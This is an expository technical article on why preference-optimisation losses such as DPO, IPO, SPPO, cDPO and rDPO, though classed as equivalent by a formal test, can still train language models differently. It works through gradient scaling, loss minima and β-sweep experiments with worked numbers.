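# Why equivalent preference objectives can still train differently: gradient scaling, numerical effects and implicit regularisation

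## Preference losses, their gradients and the degrees of equivalence

Preference optimisation adjusts a language model to fit human judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. The developer picks a loss, a number that falls as the model fits these judgements better, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to lower it. Researchers have proposed dozens of such losses since 2023, and many are equivalent on paper. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) ran an algorithm named Opal over 33 preference methods and found that ten belong to a single class.

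This kind of equivalence is a property of a formula, but a training run also depends on an optimiser, a limited number of steps and limited-precision arithmetic. Runs that minimise equivalent losses can therefore end in different models. How much they can differ depends on which equivalence holds, because the literature uses the word for several relations, some much stronger than others.

### From comparisons to a loss

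Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w that an annotator preferred, and a rejected response y_l that the annotator passed over. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written π. The policy is compared against the reference policy, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of training.

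A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6.

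To get from comparisons to a loss, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score, which in this field goes by the name of reward, and makes the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depend on the difference between their rewards:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

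Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a reward advantage of 1 raises that probability to 73%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. This preference model is an idealisation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is not a reasonable assumption for judgements pooled across many raters, but still adopts it for most of its analysis, as nearly all work in this area does.

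Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of training on preferences, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those same responses, and it measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference's. The positive coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises this movement. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops its output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

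Rafailov and colleagues' method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation is short, and Lambert explains every line of it for newcomers in *Lecture 6*.

It begins by solving the RLHF objective for its best policy. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log π(y | x) − log[π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]. The expression in square brackets does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one, and shifts the objective only by log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only where the two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

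π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. The way round this is to solve the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model the Z(x) terms cancel. The probability that the annotator prefers y_w becomes σ(βΔ), with

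Δ = [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ), the negative log-probability of the judgement that the annotator in fact made.

Δ is the margin: how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference does. At Δ = 10, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what it was at the start. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this takes an average log-probability change of only 0.025 per token, up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Some papers define the margin differently. Gaikwad's includes β, so a margin of 1 there is a Δ of 10 when β is 0.1.

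At the optimum, βΔ equals the difference in reward. For a difference of 1, the optimal Δ is 10 at β = 0.1 and 2 at β = 0.5, which is why Lambert, like most teachers of the subject, describes a large β as keeping the policy near the reference and a small one as letting it move further away. That description applies to the optimum. The DPO loss has no separate KL term, and β appears in it only as the multiplier of the margin. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β therefore also scales the gradient, and so affects how fast a run approaches the optimum.

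### From the loss to the weights

Take one pair at the first step of training, with β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The policy is still identical to the reference, so Δ = 0, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, or marginal gradient, is

dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ)

which comes to −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. A small increase in the margin would lower the loss by a twentieth of that increase. The same two formulas give the values at other margins:

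| Δ | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Marginal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.27 | 1.313 | −0.073 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.050 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.313 | −0.027 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | −0.0007 |

The gradient shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly, but it never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further.

A language model's weights, which run to billions, affect this loss only through Δ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is the marginal gradient times the gradient of Δ:

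∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The reference terms drop out because the reference policy never changes. An optimiser moves against the gradient, so the bracket gives the direction of the update, towards weights that make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor in front, a single number, determines how strongly this pair affects the weights compared with the other pairs. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of the method without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

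Many preference losses use the same margin Δ and differ only in the link function, which turns the margin into a loss. For a single pair, changing the link function rescales the gradient but leaves the bracket, and therefore the direction, unchanged. Over a batch, however, the gradient is a weighted average of many brackets, so changing the weights can change its direction.

An optimiser then uses the batch's gradient to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, a more common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. Suppose Δ rises at a rate of 2 per unit of some weight. The gradient for that weight is −0.05 × 2 = −0.1, so SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 raises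 the weight by 0.001. This raises Δ by about 0.002 and lowers the loss by about 0.0001. A training run consists of some thousands of such steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced.

### Four relations that go by the name of equivalence

The strictest relation of practical interest is scale-equivalence, in which one loss equals the other times a positive constant, plus a constant. The gradients of the two losses then differ only by that positive factor at every setting of the weights, and the losses rank all possible models identically. Kruzhilov's proposed replacement for the DPO loss, which subtracts log 2 from the loss and divides the result by β, is scale-equivalent to the original. It has the same minimisers, but its marginal gradient is −σ(−βΔ). For β = 0.1, this is −0.5 at the start of training instead of −0.05.

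Changing β does more than rescale the gradient, because β also appears inside the logistic function. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the marginal gradient at Δ = 0, but at Δ = 50 it shrinks the gradient's magnitude from about 0.0007 to about 0.00001. A factor that varies from pair to pair is not a uniform rescaling either, since it changes the pairs' relative weights.

Two losses can also share a minimiser without having parallel gradients. If 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first, the DPO loss averaged over the votes is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.73, which at β = 0.1 means a margin Δ of about 10. The average squared difference between the predicted probability and each vote, counted as 1 or 0, is lowest at the same Δ. But its gradient is half as large as DPO's at Δ = 0 and about a seventy-fifth as large at Δ = 50, so when training on many pairs, the weights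 follow different paths under the two losses. The losses share a minimiser only if the model is flexible enough to match the votes on every pair at once; a less flexible model will compromise between pairs differently under each loss. If each pair has only one vote, as in most preference datasets, neither loss has a minimum at any finite margin.

Order-equivalence is weaker still, requiring only that two objectives favour the same response in every pair. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a rival to DPO, uses the squared loss (Δ − 1/(2β))², which for β = 0.1 has its minimum for a single vote at Δ = 5. On the 100 votes above, the average IPO loss is lowest at a Δ of about 2.3, and the average DPO loss at about 10. Both values are positive, so both methods favour the majority's choice. However, the gradient of the average IPO loss is 200 times that of DPO at Δ = 0, and the two have opposite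 signs at Δ = 5, where IPO lowers the margin and DPO raises it.

Gaikwad defines equivalence in this decision-theoretic sense, in which equivalent methods have the same preference orderings and the same best decisions. Opal also records the link function, however, so it puts DPO and IPO in separate classes. Gaikwad states that equivalent methods can still have gradients of different sizes and can converge to different weights.

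The last relation is between two whole training methods, RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimum under ideal conditions. This follows from the derivation above, and the conditions are its implicit assumptions. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference gives every response a probability above zero. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods return the same policy if optimisation is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and the model can represent the best policy. The result therefore requires a model with enough capacity and data that determine the preferences.

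*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when model capacity is limited, assuming infinite data. If only the policy is too limited to express the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a restricted policy in which DPO lowers the expected reward below that of the starting policy, even with unlimited comparisons. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised it. DPO's result in this example depends on how often each pair is compared, and it learns the right reward if comparisons of the first two responses far outnumber the rest.

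*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) goes further and claims that the two objectives are equivalent only if, for every pair, the reference's log-probability lead for the rejected response is smaller than the reward difference divided by β. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation. Suppose that the reward difference is 1, β = 0.1, and the reference gives the rejected response a lead of 12. The RLHF optimum has Δ = 10, which leaves the rejected response ahead by 2. DPO, on votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model, has its minimum at the same Δ. The condition does determine whether this shared optimum ranks the better response first. With one vote per pair, DPO would keep raising Δ past 10 and so diverge from RLHF, whether or not the condition held.

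None of the four relations determines the path of a finite training run. Shi and colleagues observe that RLHF and DPO follow different trajectories and converge at different rates even where they share a solution. Kruzhilov similarly cautions, about the strictest relation, that having the same minimiser is a property of the objective and that finite trajectories can still differ with the optimiser and the implementation. A run stops after a set number of steps, whether or not it is near a minimiser, so anything that changes the length or direction of the steps can change the final model.

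Gaikwad names three reasons why equivalent methods may behave differently in practice. The first is gradient scaling. One loss has larger gradients than another, throughout training or only at certain margins, so the optimiser moves the weights by different amounts. The second is numerical effects. Two formulas that are equal in algebra can produce different values because computers round the numbers they store. The third is implicit regularisation. Many settings of the weights may fit the preference pairs equally well, and a training procedure tends to reach some of these rather than others, even though no term in the loss favours them.

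## Methods a formal test classes with DPO

Gradient scaling, rounding and implicit regularisation are easiest to study in methods whose objectives are equivalent. Opal, Gaikwad's algorithm, puts ten methods in DPO's class, but the papers that introduced some of them give losses with different minima. Those losses would produce different models even with exact arithmetic and unlimited training.

### How Opal reduces a method to a standard form

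Opal treats a preference method as a chain of operations on margins. For DPO, the margin in Gaikwad's sense is the scaled margin u = βΔ. There are three operations:

- Add gives every response a score φ and adds the difference φ(y) − φ(z) to the margin between y and z. A length penalty of 0.01 per token, for instance, costs a 200-token response a margin of 1 against a 100-token one.
- Reweight multiplies the margin by a positive weight.
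- Link passes the margin through a function, such as the logistic.

DPO's chain adds the score φ(y) = β[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], gives every pair a weight of 1 and applies −log σ.

A method is reducible if it meets three conditions. The margins must be transitive, meaning they come from one score per response, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A leads C by 2. The weight must be pair-independent, so it may vary with the prompt but not between pairs of responses to the same prompt. The link must be strictly monotone, always rising or always falling as the margin grows.

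These conditions let Opal collapse a long chain into a short one. Successive additions merge into a single sum, weights into a single product, and links into a single function. Additions and weights can also change places, because a prompt's weight s multiplies every score at that prompt alike:

s · [u + φ(y) − φ(z)] = s · u + sφ(y) − sφ(z)

This step needs pair-independence. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a method doubles only the margin between A and B. A now leads B by 2, B leads C by 1, and A still leads C by 2. No set of scores can produce those margins, because transitivity requires A to lead C by 3.

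The remaining expression is the canonical form, Add[Φ] ∘ Reweight[s(x)] ∘ Link[g]. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all margins unchanged, so Opal shifts the scores until they sum to zero. For example, 3, 1 and −1 become 2, 0 and −2. It then computes a hash, a short string that identifies the form, and classes methods with the same hash as equivalent.

When a method breaks a condition, Opal returns a witness, a small counterexample that anyone can check by hand. The witness is a cycle of responses whose margins do not sum to zero, two pairs at the same prompt with different weights, or a pair whose margin changes with the other responses in the batch.

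### Twenty-five reducible methods and eight others

Gaikwad finds 25 of the 33 methods reducible. They collapse to 14 canonical forms, of which DPO's is the most crowded.

Three of the other eight fall outside the framework because they don't work on pairwise margins. One is the older two-stage RLHF with PPO, its usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. An earlier version of the paper reduced RLHF to DPO whenever the reference stays fixed. The current version excludes RLHF, so Opal does not certify RLHF and DPO as equivalent, even though they share an optimum.

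The remaining five methods break pair-independence. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt and gives each one a reward. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is called the response's advantage, and it determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

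Gaikwad's witness uses four responses, A to D, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group of only A and B, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.2, so their advantages are 1 and −1 and the margin between them is 2.0. In the group of all four, the mean drops to 0.425 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.44. The margin between A and B falls to about 0.91, less than half its previous value, even though their rewards are the same in both groups. (Gaikwad gives 0.89, after rounding the standard deviation to 0.45.)

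The witness is sound and shows a structural difference. In a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.4 or by 0.001. DPO's margin for a pair depends only on the policy, the reference and the two responses.

### Whether the hash covers the link function

A positive verdict is harder to interpret than a witness. The formal statement of the theorem requires all three parts of the canonical form to match, including the link. The earlier version of Gaikwad's paper computed its hash from a record with separate fields for the link, the loss and β. But the current version's worked comparison of DPO with another method, SPPO, covers only their scores, not their links. The paper concludes that the two methods have the same hash because they have the same Φ.

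Neither reading reproduces the paper's table of classes. A hash of Φ alone would group IPO with DPO, because both compute the same margin against the same reference, but the table separates them. A hash that covers the link would separate them too, but it would also exclude SPPO, which uses a squared loss, and label-smoothed DPO, whose loss starts to rise at large margins. The table keeps both in DPO's class.

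The monotonicity condition doesn't settle the matter either. Opal merges the link and the final loss into one function, which must be strictly monotone. IPO's squared loss falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises, so IPO should fail, yet Gaikwad lists it as passing.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats having the same preference ordering and having the same Φ as interchangeable. The same Φ gives the same ordering, but the converse is false. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 rank three responses the same way as scores of 4, 0 and −4, but the two sets have different canonical forms. Doubling β in DPO has this effect on Φ.

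If two methods have the same Φ, they feed the same number into their loss functions. At any given setting of the weights, they therefore give the same measure of which response the model favours relative to the reference, and by how much. A match in Φ does not determine how each loss then changes the weights.

Gaikwad's warning about gradients and implicit regularisation partly covers this. But in an appendix to the same paper, Gaikwad claims that the gradients of equivalent methods always have the same sign, and that the methods therefore share all their stationary points. The methods in DPO's own class can be used to test that claim.

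### SPPO fits win rates

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO as a game between a model and its own previous version. In each round, the current model π_t generates several responses to every prompt. A small preference model estimates how often each response would beat the others, and training produces the next model, π_{t+1}. The ideal update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η · P), where P is its win rate and η a positive constant, and then divides by a normalising factor Z. In logarithms,

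log[π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] = η · P − log Z

DPO gets rid of Z by taking the difference between two responses. Wu and colleagues instead replace log Z with the constant η/2 and fit each response separately, with the loss

[log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η(P − ½)]²

Under the original SPPO objective, a response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins more should gain probability. Gaikwad instead treats SPPO as a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs, with a margin identical to DPO's "after simplification". This seems to conflict with the original paper, which presents its objective as not relying on pairwise comparisons. *S-SPPO* (2026), which proposes a modified version of the method, also describes SPPO as regression on a win rate and contrasts this with maximising a margin.

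The difference survives when only one pair is available and the preference model is certain which response wins. Write a_w and a_l for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, each multiplied by β = 1/η, so that u = a_w − a_l. Wu and colleagues give the SPPO loss in this case as (a_w − ½)² + (a_l + ½)², up to a constant factor. A little algebra splits it in two:

(a_w − ½)² + (a_l + ½)² = ½(u − 1)² + ½(a_w + a_l)²

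The first term is a squared loss on the margin, with a target of 1. The second penalises the two responses for rising or falling together, and no function of the margin can reproduce it. For example, a model with a_w = 0.5 and a_l = −0.5 and a model with a_w = −1 and a_l = −2 both have u = 1, so both have a DPO loss of 0.313. Their SPPO losses are 0 and 4.5, respectively.

With more than two responses, SPPO's target for a pair also depends on which other responses are in the group, which is the behaviour that disqualified GRPO. Suppose that in Gaikwad's example the preference model always picks the response with the higher reward. Wu and colleagues count a response's comparison with itself as half a win, so in a group of A and B the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.5. In the group of all four, A and B have win rates of 0.875 and 0.625, a gap of 0.25, so adding C and D halves the target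 for A and B.

In practice the contrast with DPO is milder at the start of a run. When the winner is certain, the first SPPO gradient has the same direction as DPO's, because both log-ratios are zero and the two squared terms push the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with equal weight. The targets are also very large. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so a response with a win rate of 0.8 has a target log-ratio of 300. If that response's log-probability starts at −200, it can gain at most 200, since no probability exceeds 1. The squared loss then never reaches its minimum and acts more like a steady upward push. Wu and colleagues report better benchmark results for SPPO than for their own DPO runs, but the methods were tuned separately, so the comparison cannot show that the loss alone caused the gap.

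### Label smoothing moves the minimum

Conservative DPO (cDPO) is closer to the original. It keeps DPO's margin and allows for annotators' mistakes by treating each vote as only probably right. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the method to Mitchell and write its loss as a weighted sum of the DPO losses for the recorded vote and for its reverse:

(1 − ε)[−log σ(u)] + ε[−log σ(−u)]

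The smoothing constant ε is the assumed probability that a vote is wrong. Since −log σ(−u) equals −log σ(u) + u, the loss simplifies to the DPO loss plus εu. Its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − (1 − ε), so the added linear term creates a minimum where σ(u) = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, this minimum is at u = ln 9, about 2.2, which corresponds to Δ of about 22 at β = 0.1. Plain DPO has no such minimum.

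At u = 3, therefore, DPO raises the margin and cDPO lowers it, since the derivatives of their losses with respect to u are about −0.047 and +0.053. The two methods are in the same class and have the same Φ, so their opposite gradient signs contradict the appendix's claim.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object to cDPO on other grounds. If annotators' votes are flipped at random, the cDPO loss averaged over the flips does not equal the DPO loss on the true votes. Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), corrects this by subtracting the loss for the reversed vote and rescaling:

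[(1 − ε)(−log σ(u)) − ε(−log σ(−u))] / (1 − 2ε)

The same identity reduces the rDPO loss to the DPO loss minus εu/(1 − 2ε), or minus 0.125u for ε = 0.1. Since rDPO has DPO's margin and weights all pairs equally, it also has the same Φ. Its linear term has the opposite sign to cDPO's. For a single pair, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows. Its derivative never rises above −0.125, while DPO's tends to zero and cDPO's to +0.1.

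The three losses thus interpret the same recorded preference differently. Under cDPO, it justifies only moderate confidence. rDPO gives each recorded preference extra weight, because on average the correct labels must make up for the flipped ones. In experiments on film reviews and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO withstood noisy labels better than DPO or cDPO. Gaikwad advises choosing among equivalent methods for numerical stability rather than expected final performance. That advice is wrong for these three losses, since the reason for using cDPO or rDPO is to end up with a different model.

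### Two votes against one

Mixed votes give every one of these losses a finite minimum, which makes them easier to compare. Suppose that three annotators compare responses A and B, two prefer A and one prefers B. With u as A's scaled margin over B, the total logistic loss is

−2 log σ(u) − log σ(−u)

Its derivative is 3σ(u) − 2, which is zero where σ(u) = 2/3, so the minimum is at u = ln 2, or about 0.69. A squared loss with a target of 1 for each vote gives

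2(u − 1)² + (u + 1)²

Its derivative is 6u − 2, so its minimum is at u = 1/3. Between these two values, the logistic loss raises A's margin and the squared loss lowers it.

| Loss | Best u after one vote for A | Best u after two votes for A and one for B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | none | 0.69 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | none | 0.89 |
| Squared, target 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
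| SPPO, single-pair form | 1 | 0.33 |

(IPO is the squared loss with a target of ½ in the notation of its original paper, which halves both of its values. Wu and colleagues write it with a target of 1.)

Every minimum in the table is positive, so each loss favours the majority's choice. This makes the losses order-equivalent, which is all that the definition by ranking and best decisions requires for a single pair. The minima do not differ because squared losses are non-monotone. The exponential loss e⁻ᵘ decreases steadily, as DPO's does, but its minimum on these three votes is still different from DPO's, at half of ln 2, or about 0.35.

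Even order-equivalence can fail once there are more responses, because a model also ranks pairs that nobody compared. Suppose 99 of 100 annotators prefer A to C, 90 of 100 prefer D to C, and 90 of 100 prefer B to D, but nobody compares A with B. A sufficiently flexible model can reach the best margin on all three comparisons at once, and those margins then determine its margin between A and B by addition.

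Under DPO, A leads C by ln 99, or 4.60. B leads D by ln 9 and D leads C by the same amount, so B leads C by 4.39 and A finishes 0.20 ahead of B. Under cDPO with ε = 0.1, smoothing shrinks the margin from the near-unanimous vote much more than the other two margins. A then leads C by 2.11 and B leads C by 3.03, so B finishes 0.92 ahead of A. The squared loss with a target of 1 also puts B first, by 0.62.

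All three losses match the majority on every pair that annotators judged. But DPO and cDPO, which Opal puts in one class, can still lead to different rankings of two responses. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, a model trained to the DPO optimum prefers A, while one trained to the cDPO optimum on the same votes prefers B.

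## DPO multiplied by a constant, under SGD and under Adam

When two losses are scale-equivalent, the optimiser determines whether the constant factor between them affects the trained model. SGD multiplies the length of each step by this factor, while Adam divides most of it out. In DPO the factor is β, which practitioners often change. Kruzhilov worked out both cases in August 2026 and ran experiments on them.

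### A matching rule for SGD

In DPO's marginal gradient, −βσ(−βΔ), only the β in front is a constant factor, since the one inside σ affects different pairs differently. Kruzhilov's normalised loss, whose marginal gradient is −σ(−βΔ), removes that factor:

L_norm = [−log σ(βΔ) − log 2] / β

Subtracting log 2 makes the loss start at zero for every β. Dividing by β alone would make it start at (log 2)/β, which is 69 for β = 0.01 and grows without bound as β approaches zero. In that limit, the normalised loss tends to −Δ/2, which has a constant slope. Kruzhilov presents this as a limiting case and does not recommend it as a default, because nothing in it favours a finite margin. Runs at β = 0 were less stable than the others.

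SGD changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Because ∇L_norm = ∇L/β, the two losses produce the same change if

η_norm = β · η

With β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0002 on the standard loss, the normalised loss needs a learning rate of 0.000002 to match. If both runs start from the same weights and see the same pairs in the same order, their first steps are identical, and so is every later step. In exact arithmetic, they therefore produce the same model. If the learning rate stayed at 0.0002, the first step on the normalised loss would be 100 times as long.

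Kruzhilov tested the rule by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter model, on HelpSteer3, a dataset with 36,299 human-annotated training pairs. The experiment used eight runs per loss at β = 0.01, paired by seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. The trained models were then compared on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares their responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and IFEval, in which a program checks whether they followed instructions such as a word limit.

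| Measure (%) | Standard loss | Normalised loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 54.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 1.4 | 0.63 |
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | 80.1 ± 1.0 | 81.2 ± 0.9 | 0.11 |
| IFEval, strict, by instruction | 86.2 ± 0.7 | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 0.08 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though Kruzhilov rightly adds that eight seeds can't rule out a small systematic effect. The normalised loss was ahead on all seven win-rate and accuracy measures, but these are weaker evidence than seven independent measures would be, because three are variants of the same win rate and four are variants of IFEval. In a second comparison, with four seeds at each of two values of β, the standard loss was ahead on strict IFEval accuracy by prompt, by 0.4 and 0.1 points, so chance seems the likelier explanation. Algebraically, the losses themselves can't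 produce a difference, so any real gap would have to come from the computation, through rounding, non-deterministic arithmetic or some detail of the code.

All of this evidence comes from a single-author preprint. Its largest model, Qwen3-4B, has four billion parameters. All its runs use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, totalling 33 million parameters for Qwen3-4B. The matching rule is algebra and holds at any scale, but the measured effect sizes may not carry over to larger models or to training that updates all the weights.

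### Changing β at a fixed learning rate

Few people divide their loss by β, and many try several values of β without adjusting the learning rate, which changes both the constant factor and the shape of the loss. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the change of shape for SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference policy. As in DPO, a larger β strengthens the gradients of pairs that the model ranks wrongly and weakens those of pairs that it already separates well.

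By the usual rule of thumb, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3 with SGD, a learning rate of 0.0002 and six passes through the data (epochs). In the first four settings, with β at 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, the KL divergence from the reference came to 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 per token. The policy moved furthest at an intermediate β. A denser sweep gave the same shape:

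| β | KL per token | Mean margin Δ | Ceiling on Δ in the threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 380 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 171 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The left side of the table shows the effect of the factor in front of the gradient. At the first step Δ = 0, so the gradient with respect to Δ is exactly −β/2. Consistent with this, the measured gradients divided by β are constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β.

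The last column comes from a simple model of when training stops. Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops having any noticeable effect once its marginal gradient falls below a tolerance τ. This single number stands in for the randomness of the batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β σ(−βΔ) = τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

For β below 2τ, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start, and the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the ceiling Δ* rises and then falls. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero and writing v for β/τ − 1 gives log v = 1 + 1/v. This holds at v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ. Beyond the peak, the logarithm grows too slowly to make up for the division by β. In units of 1/τ, Δ* is 0.23 at β = 3τ, 0.28 at the peak, 0.22 at 10τ and 0.05 at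 100τ.

The measured peak lies between 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a τ of about 0.0006. Fitting the whole curve of mean margins gives 0.00064, the value used for the table. Both estimates come from the same sweep, so Kruzhilov treats their agreement as a check of internal consistency, not a successful prediction.

The model matches the general shape of the results but is less accurate about the dead zone. It predicts that the zone covers every β up to about 0.0012, yet the run at 0.001 moved further from the reference than the run at 0.02. Kruzhilov attributes movement inside the zone to random variation between batches. The fit also needs a free scaling factor, because the mean margin at the peak was 152, about a third of the ceiling.

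A peak would also appear without any tolerance, simply because training ends after a fixed number of steps. For a single pair, each SGD step raises the margin by about η g² β σ(−βΔ), where g is the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the weights. If g stayed constant, adding up these steps over a run would give

βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1 = β² g² H

where H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. When β is small, this makes Δ proportional to β, and when β is large, Δ falls as β rises. The peak is at βΔ = 2. With Kruzhilov's rough estimates of g and H, about 250 and 0.91, it should occur near β = 0.012, roughly four times the measured value. Part of the error comes from g, which is not constant and grew during training. So this account doesn't predict the location well either, but it does show that the rise and fall alone are no evidence for a stopping threshold.

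In both accounts, the peak's location depends on the learning rate. A higher rate lowers τ and raises H, and either change moves the peak towards a smaller β. The best β found in a sweep at one learning rate therefore depends partly on that rate.

For the normalised loss, the stopping condition is σ(−βΔ) = τ, and the ceiling becomes

Δ* = (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ)

This falls steadily as β rises, with no dead zone and no peak. By the matching rule, however, a normalised run at learning rate η is equivalent to a standard run at η/β. The dead zone disappears because small β now gets a much higher effective learning rate. Anyone using the standard loss can make the same adjustment by hand, and Kruzhilov claims only that the parameterisation is cleaner, not that it leads to a better optimum.

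### Loss curves that coincide while the models differ

Kruzhilov trained two configurations of the standard loss on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 training pairs with AI-generated ratings. One used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005, so the product ηβ was the same. Because β differs, the two objectives are not scale-equivalent. On mixed votes their minima also differ, since the best margin at β = 0.01 is twice the best margin at β = 0.02. The usual way of monitoring a run would not reveal the difference.

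| After six epochs, mean of four seeds | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token from the reference | 0.814 | 0.278 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

From the end of the first epoch, the two validation losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other, while the first run's KL divergence was between 2.9 and 4.1 times the second's. The second run, which stayed closer to the reference, had a win rate about 14 points higher.

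The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved its log-probabilities twice as far. Comparing validation losses therefore doesn't show which β is better, because the same loss corresponds to a different margin at each β.

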